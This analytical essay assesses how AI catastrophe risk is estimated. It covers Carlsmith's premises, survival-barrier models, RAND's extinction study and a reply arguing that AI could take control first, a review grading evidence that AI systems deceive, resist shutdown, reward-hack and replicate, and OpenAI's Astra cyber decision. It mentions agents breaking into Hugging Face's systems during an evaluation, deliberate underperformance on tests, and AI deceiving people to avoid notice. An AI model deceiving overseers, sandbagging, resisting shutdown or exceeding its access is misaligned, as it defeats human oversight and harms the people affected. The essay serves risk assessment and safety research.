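| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
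| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer is close to the survey median, but readers can see how it was calculated. Someone who thinks 10 percent is a better figure for the third premise can change it, and the total falls to about 1.3 percent. The premises also don't specify companies, agents or months. The race ending of *AI 2027* would make all six true, but so would a vast number of other stories, so the probability that all six are true can be 5 percent even though each story is extremely unlikely.

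Carlsmith warns that the method has biases. People may fail to imagine a world where the early premises are true, and so treat the later ones as more independent than they are. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, which makes the result depend on the number of premises. At 90 percent each, five premises give 59 percent, ten give 35 percent, and twenty give 12 percent. Advocates and sceptics could therefore shift the estimated risk in their favour by merging or splitting premises, respectively.

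Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall, and Trump won. One surprise doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so 50 percent was probably too low for the sixth.

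As a check, Carlsmith shortened his argument to three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gave about 5 percent. He admits this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He adds that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. He would also add a percentage point or two for possible catastrophes that don't fit his premises.

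He trusts the overall probability even less than the premises. It fell to about 1 percent with low but defensible inputs and rose to about 40 percent with high ones. His own best estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. The calculation is too unstable to settle whether an expensive measure is worthwhile, but it shows which judgments the answer depends on.

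### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, published in 2025, begin from the other end. They ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and find four main possibilities:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
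4. People can reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy humanity.

Humanity needs only one of these barriers to hold. If each has a 50 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. A pessimist who gives each barrier a 10 percent chance gets 66 percent, and an optimist who gives each 90 percent gets 0.01 percent. Cappelen and colleagues think every barrier faces serious problems, so they consider the optimist overconfident and put the risk at 5 percent or more. Someone who sees an 80 percent chance that at least one of the first two barriers holds would need to give the last two a combined chance of more than 75 percent to get a risk below 5 percent.

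They say the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio of the two probabilities of destruction. The probabilities of survival, 99.99 and 34 percent, differ only by a factor of about three.

Both methods multiply the conditional probabilities of everything that must go wrong, but caution affects their results differently. Someone who hesitates to go above 50 percent for any of Carlsmith's six premises gets a risk of at most 1.6 percent. If the same person hesitates to go above 50 percent that any of the four barriers will hold, the risk is at least 6.25 percent. Both answers feel modest because the burden of proof has moved. The philosopher Vredenburgh notes in a commentary that people usually assume humanity will go on existing and ask what could end it, whereas here they assume powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could save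 it.

Neither starting point is neutral, so it makes sense to try both and see whether the answers agree. But the 5 percent in *AI Survival Stories* doesn't confirm Carlsmith's, because it covers a few thousand years instead of about 50 and counts any outcome in which the population collapses or people can no longer make meaningful choices.

### Barriers that fail together

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the 50 percent for each barrier overlooks how the barriers are connected. People will probably use AI to supervise AI. If alignment has failed and the systems have the wrong goals, this kind of oversight fails too. Suppose that oversight is as likely to depend on aligned AI as not. Its chance of working after alignment has failed is then 25 percent instead of 50, and the risk of destruction rises to

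0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%

This is an increase of half, though Grossi calls it about a third. If some oversight also depends on a research ban, which has failed too by that stage, he gets 10.4 percent.

Grossi's numbers assume that people who know nothing should treat the kinds of oversight as equally likely, a principle he admits is controversial. In the original model, the 50 percent was already the chance that oversight works *after* alignment fails, so someone who had thought about how the two are connected could have included that in the estimate. But Grossi is right that a person who writes down 50 percent out of ignorance probably hasn't thought about it.

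The barriers can also undermine each other, which a list of separate barriers leaves out. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. Grossi describes the opposite case, in which an attempted ban cuts off research funding, powerful AI arrives anyway, and people understand it less well than they would have without the ban.

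An incomplete list of ways to survive causes even more trouble. A fifth, unknown way with a 50 percent chance would lower the risk from 6.25 to about 3.1 percent, and four unknown ways with 50 percent each would lower it to about 0.4 percent. Grossi concludes that the model can't supply a definite number, or even a range, for the overall risk. This goes a little too far, because knowing nothing about a possible way to survive is no reason to give it a 50 percent chance. Anyone who adds unknown ways to survive, or unknown ways to die, should be able to say why they are likely.

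### Pricing the story

The people who invent a story are badly placed to judge its probability, because they have spent months making every step seem natural. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who price risks, would then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would start again.

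The proposal builds on an exercise that American insurers already do. For 2024, the government's terrorism insurance programme described a scenario in which a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday at 11 a.m. and scatters radioactive caesium over the city. It specified the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods downwind, and asked insurers to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

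Insurers need a detailed story because nobody can estimate the damage from "a terrorist attack somewhere". But an insurer that based its prices on the probability of one particular bomb going off at an exact place and time would charge almost nothing, so the story has to stand for a class of similar attacks. Carpenter and colleagues start from a simple insurance model in which events of a given kind occur at random at some average rate, and each causes a random loss. If radioactive attacks on American cities happened once every 200 years on average and cost $40 billion each, the expected loss would be $200 million a year.

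Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who looks only at past events gives the last two groups no weight. Each new scenario moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second, where an independent underwriter can give it little weight if it is far-fetched. The method could therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

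The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of this, because it asked insurers what the bomb would cost but not how likely it was. Underwriters know a great deal about property damage and injured workers, but they have no record of claims from AI systems that escaped human control, so their probabilities would be judgments like everyone else's. Human extinction is even harder to price. It would leave no one to make or pay a claim, so an underwriter would lose nothing by getting the price wrong. The method is better suited to smaller steps on the way, such as the theft of an AI model or a system copying itself onto a company's servers. An underwriter could price these events and compare the prices with what happens over the next few years.

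## Two reports that judged plausibility without a probability

Underwriters have to estimate a catastrophe's probability to price it. Two recent reports tried to assess whether an AI catastrophe is plausible without estimating how likely it is. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could kill everyone. In October 2026 a review examined how good the experimental evidence is that people could lose control of AI systems. The lack of numbers is understandable, since survey estimates differ enormously, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is probably right that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds".

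### A hypothesis that RAND tried to break

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician wrote RAND's report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team was sceptical about extinction through AI and about the value of forecasts that put its probability by 2100 somewhere between 0 and 10 percent. It started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. It then tried to find such a scenario.

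The team counted only the death of every human being as extinction, because a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team also considered only whether an AI could succeed in exterminating humanity and set aside whether it would try.

The RAND report examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale interference with the climate). The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's verdict on each. The team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Vermeer explains that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter.

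The team could not tell whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them too. Geoengineering was the strongest challenge to the report's hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but some greenhouse gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide. The report calls their mass release a "true extinction threat" and a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis, though it says AI's role is unclear.

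According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing;
4. the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have died.

An AI that lacked any one of the four conditions would fail, and Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But an AI could meet the first condition without valuing extinction for its own sake, if it decided that people were in the way of some other goal. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally.

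### What a failed search for obstacles adds

Vermeer's article calls pandemics "a plausible extinction threat", while the report says only that the team could not rule out extinction. People can say that they cannot rule something out before they have looked into it, so the phrase by itself means no more than "possible". It means more when sceptics have searched for a decisive obstacle and failed to find one.

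How much a failed search for obstacles should raise the odds that a route is feasible depends on how good the team is at finding them. Suppose a route is either feasible for a sufficiently capable AI or blocked by a decisive obstacle. If it is feasible, the team will find no such obstacle. If it is blocked, a team that finds such obstacles 80 percent of the time will miss this one 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failed search then multiplies the odds of feasibility by 1/0.2, or 5. If the team would find the obstacle only 10 percent of the time, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.1. The nuclear verdict is some evidence that this team could recognise an obstacle, but RAND has studied nuclear war for decades and may be worse at spotting what would stop a pathogen.

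These are only the odds that an AI with the right capabilities could succeed. The probability that one will succeed also depends on whether anyone builds such a system, whether it acquires the objective, and whether people stop it. RAND estimated none of these, so a reader can accept its conclusion about pathogens and still put the probability of extinction at 10 percent or at one in a million.

The search was still useful because it replaced a bare possibility with a mechanism and a list of conditions that others can dispute. That makes the pathogen scenario plausible in the sense of having specific support. For the geoengineering scenario, the team had good reasons to think that someone could make the earth uninhabitable this way, but less to say about why AI would make it more likely. Unlike the danger in Teller's scenario, which came from the bomb itself, this danger comes from the gases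 and would exist without AI.

If "conclusively" in the hypothesis means leaving no serious doubt, a scenario with a 30 percent chance of killing everyone would not refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis also covers every scenario anyone could describe, so one good example would refute it, but findings about three routes could not establish it. The Sociable quotes the report's further warning that an adversary might combine several methods. An obstacle that would defeat each method alone might not defeat them together, so examining the routes one at a time can make extinction look harder to cause than it is.

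### Would an AI take control first?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risks, replied the following month in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The group asked why a future AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND chose, and argued that RAND left out the most important threat, in which AI takes control of humanity first. The AI could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, so the danger begins at a much lower level of capability than RAND assumed.

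The Observatory cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam to show how little killing a takeover requires. The bombing killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. The ratio is misleading, because a large German army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days and could have bombed other cities. But the Observatory is right that conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they conquer. Isolated survivors are much less of an obstacle to a ruler with unlimited time than to one who must finish before the power stations fail.

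A commenter objected that the Observatory was moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately studied methods of extinction, and that it should have given a concrete example of its own. Both objections have some merit. The Observatory suggests that an AI might manipulate the media or hire people with stolen money, but it doesn't explain how this would lead to permanent control. But a permanent loss of control could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, and RAND's question doesn't cover that possibility.

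The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it. It is frustrated that the debate "hinges on whether one thinks a particular scenario is plausible or not". This is too pessimistic, because RAND's arithmetic about warheads and survivors gives people a reason to change their minds about one scenario, whatever they thought beforehand.

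### RAND's advice still depends on a probability

Vermeer asks whether the possibility of extinction means people should follow the precautionary principle and shut AI down. The principle has many versions, but the usual idea is that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing protection against serious or irreversible harm. He answers no, because people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and should not give them up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and investment in AI safety research.

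The break-even formula shows that his answer assumes something about the probability. Suppose a shutdown would cost $40 trillion in lost benefits and remove half of the risk of extinction. If we count eight billion lives at $1 million each, it breaks even at a probability of

$40 trillion / (0.5 × $8,000 trillion) = 1 in 100

On these invented figures, someone who accepted the 5 percent from the 2023 survey should favour the shutdown, and someone who accepted the superforecasters' 0.38 percent should oppose it. Vermeer may well be right to oppose it, since a real shutdown might do far more harm or achieve far less than in this example. But pointing out that AI has benefits or that the catastrophe is uncertain doesn't settle the matter.

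His other recommendations don't have this problem. Better surveillance for pandemics would save lives even if no AI ever misbehaved, and he makes the same argument for safety research, which also reduces smaller and more certain harms. If these benefits alone cover the cost of a measure, its break-even probability for extinction through AI is zero, and people who disagree completely about that risk can all support it.

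### Nineteen studies of eight properties

Vermeer mentions that developers have already observed AI with a capacity for scheming and deception. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong such observations are as evidence for loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess, but nobody had systematically graded the evidence for it before this paper.

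The review covers one form of loss of control, in which a system resists human oversight and seeks power although nobody intended it to. It leaves out the gradual handover of decisions to machines, which worries Chappell. It lists eight properties, drawn from earlier writing, that could contribute to such an outcome, and rates 19 studies that tested for them. Some studies bear on several properties, so there are 25 assessments.

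Each assessment has three ratings. *Construct validity* is high if the study measures the property it claims to measure. *Content validity* is high if it covers all the important aspects of that property, and *external validity* is high if the results would hold outside the experiment. A driving test, for instance, has construct validity if people pass because they can drive and not because they have memorised the examiner's route. It has content validity if it covers motorways and reversing as well as parking, and external validity if people who pass also drive well in ordinary traffic.

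Construct validity is a particular problem in tests of AI. A model that recognises a test question may understand its own situation, or it may have seen the question in its training data. Uuk and colleagues also cite a comparison with the ape-language research of the 1970s, as a warning that researchers may be too ready to see humanlike strategy in AI behaviour.

Three of the authors rated every assessment independently as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. They also noted whether the study was evidence for the property or against it. The ratings then determine a label:

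- If any of the three ratings is "insufficient", the study is *speculative* evidence, whichever way it points.
- If none is "insufficient" and at least two are "caution", the study makes the property *weakly plausible* or *weakly implausible*, depending on its direction.
- If none is "insufficient" and at least two are "reasonable", the label is *highly plausible* or *highly implausible*.

A property counts as highly plausible overall if at least one study supports that label and no other study provides even weak evidence against the property. It is weakly plausible if no study supports a stronger label and most of the evidence favors the property. It is speculative if every study is speculative or if the evidence for and against the property is roughly balanced. The same rules apply in reverse to the implausible labels.

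| Property | What the system would do | Assessments for / against | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plan, use tools and pursue goals on its own | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Make and maintain copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursue a goal that looked right in training but is wrong in later use | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Change people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
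| Reward hacking | Exploit flaws in the rewards that train it | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resist shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Know what it is and what circumstances it is in, and act on that | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Create false beliefs in order to achieve something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible |

No property reached "highly plausible". Only one of the 25 assessments earned a "highly" label at all, and it was evidence *against* situational awareness.

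### How autonomous replication became "speculative"

Two of the studies concern autonomous replication. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported evidence that AI systems can do it, and Black and colleagues (2025) reported evidence that they fall short. Both studies received a "reasonable" for construct validity and a "caution" for each of the other two criteria. Because each has two cautions and no "insufficient", the first makes autonomous replication weakly plausible and the second makes it weakly implausible. With one study on each side, the evidence is balanced, so the property is speculative.

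The label "speculative" is misleading here. In the review's basic scheme it stands for evidence of very low quality, but these two studies are rated higher than the two on self-preservation, which received only cautions and were still labelled "weakly plausible". The evidence on replication is fairly good by the review's standards, but it conflicts. A reader who sees only the labels will think it is the poorest of the eight and will reasonably want better tests. When two decent tests disagree, though, the first thing to ask is whether they measured the same thing. Uuk and colleagues suggest that they didn't quite, because one tested many separate tasks and the other fewer but more integrated scenarios.

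The label could also have resulted from the ratings of content validity, which one of the three raters judged insufficient in both studies. If a second rater had agreed, both studies would have been labelled speculative, and so would the property.

### How much weight the labels can bear

All three raters are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. If that made them more inclined to see danger, their modest verdict is more credible. They also chose studies partly because they were influential, which probably favoured striking demonstrations of danger over null results.

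The raters agreed unanimously on 60 percent of the 75 ratings, and a majority settled all but one of the rest. They had some access to the same AI-generated comments on the studies, so they were not fully independent. A more serious problem is that 79 percent of individual ratings were "caution". When nearly every study gets the same grade, the grade mostly shows the direction of the study's findings.

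The labels also depend on how strict the raters are. Uuk and colleagues estimate that a stricter rater would call six of the eight properties speculative, and that a more generous one would call all eight at least weakly plausible and two of them, agency and strategic deception, highly plausible. The result for deception seems to break their own rule, because one study points against deception. A generous rater would rate that study's quality higher, but it would still count against deception and so should still rule out the "highly plausible" label.

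From these labels, the review concludes that loss of control as a whole is "weakly plausible". It says this only summarises the evidence on the separate properties, because nobody knows how they combine. But it also describes the properties as necessary for loss of control. If all eight were necessary, loss of control could be no more probable than situational awareness, the property with the least favourable label. Probably not all of them are. Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, for example, look like two different ways for a system to end up with the wrong goal, and either would be enough.

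The negative verdict on situational awareness will also become outdated sooner than the positive ones. One 2025 model with a property is enough to show that AI systems can have it, but later models may have properties that earlier ones lacked. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it does not include the 2026 incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' wishes and affected real organisations. Those incidents are mainly relevant to the gap in external validity.

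### Weakly plausible and yet probable

Uuk and colleagues define plausibility as the strength and direction of the available evidence, and say it is not an estimate of probability. "Weakly plausible" therefore doesn't mean "unlikely". Suppose someone is 60 percent confident, on theoretical grounds, that future AI systems will deceive their makers when it suits them. An experiment then produces a result that is twice as likely if this is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1.5 to 3, and the person's confidence rises from 60 to 75 percent. The scenario is probable, but it is only weakly plausible by this definition because the experimental evidence is weak.

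Strong evidence can also leave a scenario improbable, if the starting credence was low enough. In both cases the label roughly describes the factor by which the evidence changes the odds, and a reader needs a starting credence to work out a probability. An "insufficient" rating for construct validity fits this description well. If memorisation would have produced the same result as awareness, the factor is close to 1, as it was for the husband's DNA in Dahlman's murder case.

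The analogy fails when there are several studies, because Bayes' rule lets evidence accumulate and the review's rules don't. Four studies found strategic deception weakly plausible, and one found it weakly implausible. If each positive result doubled the odds and the negative one halved them, the odds would rise eightfold, raising a credence of 10 percent to 47 percent. Under the review's rules, a hundred weak studies would still yield only "weakly plausible". That limit is defensible if the studies share the same weakness. Most of the deception experiments strongly guided the model towards deceiving, and repeating them wouldn't remove that flaw. But if the studies have different flaws, the limit discards information.

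The ratings also count only experiments. The review mentions a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and others that, under most reward functions, a certain kind of AI agent does best by seeking power, in the sense of keeping its options open. Such theoretical arguments don't affect the labels, although a mechanism can be a specific reason in favour of a scenario. Loss of control may therefore have been plausible before the first of the 19 studies, and a scenario the review calls speculative may have a respectable theory behind it.

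*The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) gives a different definition. It reviews how risk analysts use the word and concludes that plausibility combines how likely a scenario is with how strong the knowledge behind that judgment is. It recommends stating both explicitly, by giving the likelihood as an *imprecise probability* (a range instead of a single figure) and judging the strength of the knowledge separately.

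Someone who followed this advice might say that loss of control has a probability between 0.1 and 60 percent and that the supporting knowledge is weak. It would then be clear that "weak" describes the knowledge and doesn't mean "unlikely". Uuk and colleagues cite the definition but leave out the likelihood, because most of the studies they reviewed give no probabilities and any exact figure would be hard to justify.

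However, even a very wide range can settle a decision without an exact figure. If we count only people now alive, the $100 billion restriction breaks even at a probability of 1 in 8,000, and every value between 0.1 and 60 percent is above that. A range from one in a million to 10 percent would still justify the $10 million study, which breaks even at 1 in 8 million, but would leave the restriction undecided. The label "weakly plausible" isn't enough to decide on either the study or the restriction.

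The definition that Glette-Iversen and colleagues propose doesn't clearly rank claims by plausibility. A lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning, and the knowledge behind that judgment is excellent. A new, untested theory about AI may have a sizeable chance of being right, but the knowledge behind that judgment is poor. It isn't obvious which is more plausible, and a single word would hide the difference. Some AI companies use "plausible" in their safety rules, where its meaning can decide what they have to do. For that purpose, it would be safer to report the likelihood and the strength of the knowledge behind it separately.

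### Dangers that nobody can safely test

The most realistic test of whether an AI system can escape human control would give it a real chance to escape. Responsible researchers won't do that, so they use simulations and test separate skills. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that high external validity may be unachievable for the most dangerous properties, and that loss of control may therefore look less well supported than an equally serious risk with simpler causes.

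Their rules don't strictly require high external validity, since two "reasonable" ratings out of three are enough for a "highly plausible" label. The one study that earned the label had a "caution" for external validity. But safety also limits content validity, because a complete test of autonomous replication would have to include the steps that make it dangerous. A safe study can therefore get a "reasonable" rating only for construct validity, so it can't earn the "highly plausible" label, however real the danger is.

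A negative result is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a system capable of strategic deception might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. Taken too far, this argument would make the danger impossible to disprove, since failure would count as evidence of deception. The argument is strongest when researchers have independent evidence that a system can recognise tests.

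Whether the grading penalises such dangers depends on what people infer from a low grade. If researchers would lack strong evidence whether or not a danger was real, the lack of it shouldn't change anyone's credence in the danger. A regulator who ranked risks by their grades and spent money only on the top few would be wrongly treating that lack as evidence against the danger. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to adjust the evidence they expect to the kind of risk, though they don't say by how much.

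Such an adjustment needs limits, because the mugger's magic powers are untestable too. It seems fair if a mechanism suggests danger and the people making the claim have done the safe tests and can explain which test is unsafe and why. The research on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere met this standard.

### Precaution as a reason to look for evidence

Uuk and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, but to a milder version than the one Vermeer rejects. They accept that a society would exhaust its resources if it tried to guard against every imaginable risk, and conclude that weak evidence of a catastrophic danger is a reason to get better evidence, for example through independent assessments of AI systems and rules for reporting incidents. Their test is whether the uncertainty is "sufficiently non-trivial to warrant sustained analytical attention". This is a threshold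 for discussion. The phrase is as vague as the 1 percent that Thorstad objected to, but a calculation can make the idea more precise.

The $100 billion restriction removes 10 percent of the risk, so it breaks even at a credence of 1 in 10 if the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A government with a credence of 5 percent shouldn't adopt it. Suppose research has a one in four chance of raising that credence to 20 percent, and otherwise lowers it to zero. At 20 percent, the restriction has an expected benefit of $200 billion, for a net gain of $100 billion. A one in four chance of that gain is worth $25 billion, so the government could reasonably spend up to that much on the research, even though it shouldn't yet pay for the restriction.

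Research is worth this much only because the result could change the decision. It would be worth nothing for this purpose if the government would never adopt the restriction, or if the only safe tests were too weak to move the government's credence past 10 percent. This is a problem for the review's advice, because the most dangerous properties are also the hardest to test. Incident reports may help, since they can supply evidence from real use without a dangerous experiment. But some failures may go undetected, and Uuk and colleagues note that the worst may be impossible to recover from.

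Waiting for evidence can also be harmful. The research in the example would be much less useful if the result arrived after the catastrophe, or after the restriction had become impractical. The review warns that unless people deliberately speed up safety work, it is unlikely to keep up with the growth of AI capabilities. A government that spends years collecting evidence without deciding which result would make it act is postponing protection because of uncertainty, which is what the precautionary principle was meant to prevent.

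## OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra: acting because a danger cannot be ruled out

One way to avoid waiting forever for better evidence is to decide in advance which results will lead to action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tries to do this with two thresholds. The first limits the dangers OpenAI tracks to plausible ones, and the second determines when safeguards apply. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened the safeguards for its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the most dangerous level.

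### A causal pathway to severe harm

The framework is about "severe harm", which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is bad enough, but far short of extinction. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm", and advanced AI must enable it.
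2. *Measurable*: tests can show how close a model is to being able to cause the harm.
3. *Severe*: there is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to severe harm.
4. *Net new*: nobody could cause the same harm, on the same scale or as cheaply, with the tools of about 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly prevent it once it had begun.

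The first criterion is close to plausibility in the sense of specific support, since it requires a mechanism, not a probability. It is also easy to meet. Teller's 1942 suggestion that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere would have met it before anyone had done a calculation.

The other criteria exclude much more. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. It also leaves out autonomous replication, because it considers the account of how that would cause harm too immature. OpenAI studies both as "Research Categories", without setting thresholds for them. A plausible and very severe danger can therefore lack a threshold because it is hard to measure, much as the most dangerous properties in the review of loss of control were the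 hardest to test.

OpenAI also uses "plausible" in another sense. The framework covers any new release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Judging whether a particular model might be that capable requires something like a probability, so a causal pathway is not enough. OpenAI doesn't say how large the chance must be.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days

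Each tracked capability has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

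On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments, but gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

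The framework's instruction for a Critical model was more drastic. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had noted that the responses to Critical capabilities were still unspecified. OpenAI had therefore defined when it must act but had not finished planning its response when it needed one. It let some work on Astra continue under requirements it was still putting in place. That may have been sensible, but a company that writes its requirements during an emergency has only partly committed itself in advance.

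OpenAI was also slowing down for another reason. That summer, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Not all of this delay should be attributed to OpenAI's inability to rule out a danger.

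On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model. By then OpenAI had much more specific evidence. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. This was weak evidence, because the answers might have been in the training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

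Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a web file, the attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra found several flaws that together gave an ordinary user full control.

These results come much closer to the definition of Critical than results from a test on known flaws would, but they don't quite match it. The definition requires *many* critical systems and no human intervention, whereas OpenAI announced success against one browser and one operating system, and said only that nobody needs to guide "each step". OpenAI still had to judge that a model with these results would succeed against other systems. That judgment seems reasonable, and if it is wrong, the result is too much caution for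 a while.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It doesn't seem to have done so. *Path to Astra*, its September announcement, still linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to the April 2025 update, and its *Safety* page listed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. OpenAI said in August that it would "evolve" the framework, but the definition of "plausible" is apparently still the one from April 2025.

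### Earlier precautions

Before Astra, Anthropic had also treated a model as dangerous without proof. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" safeguards, the third level in its safety policy, although it had not established that the model was capable enough to require them. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model, but could no longer do so because Claude's knowledge relevant to biological and other weapons kept improving.

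OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but still treated it as High. In February 2026 it did the same for the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

| Model | Date | Level applied without proof | Main response |
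|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Better protection against theft of the model, and blocks on help with such weapons |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, for biology and chemistry | Safeguards against misuse from launch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High, for cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse from launch |
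| Astra | August 2026 | Critical, for cybersecurity | Stricter security during development, and a pause for work that didn't meet it |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with new laws, describes this as a general practice. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out a crossing, "even in the absence of direct evidence that it has occurred". The Astra decision was more demanding than the earlier ones because a Critical rating affects research inside the company as well as what users can do.

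### Why this doesn't make every fear actionable

When OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, it must have meant that the tests which used to exclude that level no longer did. It cannot have meant only that the probability was above zero, because that was also true of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High.

OpenAI notes that failing some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't show that it has. A model that can't exploit known flaws is very unlikely to exploit unknown ones, but one that can may still be unable to find new flaws. Suppose a Critical model would fail such a test 1 percent of the time and a less capable model half the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure divides the odds that the model is Critical by 50, while a pass only about doubles them (0.99/0.5 ≈ 2).

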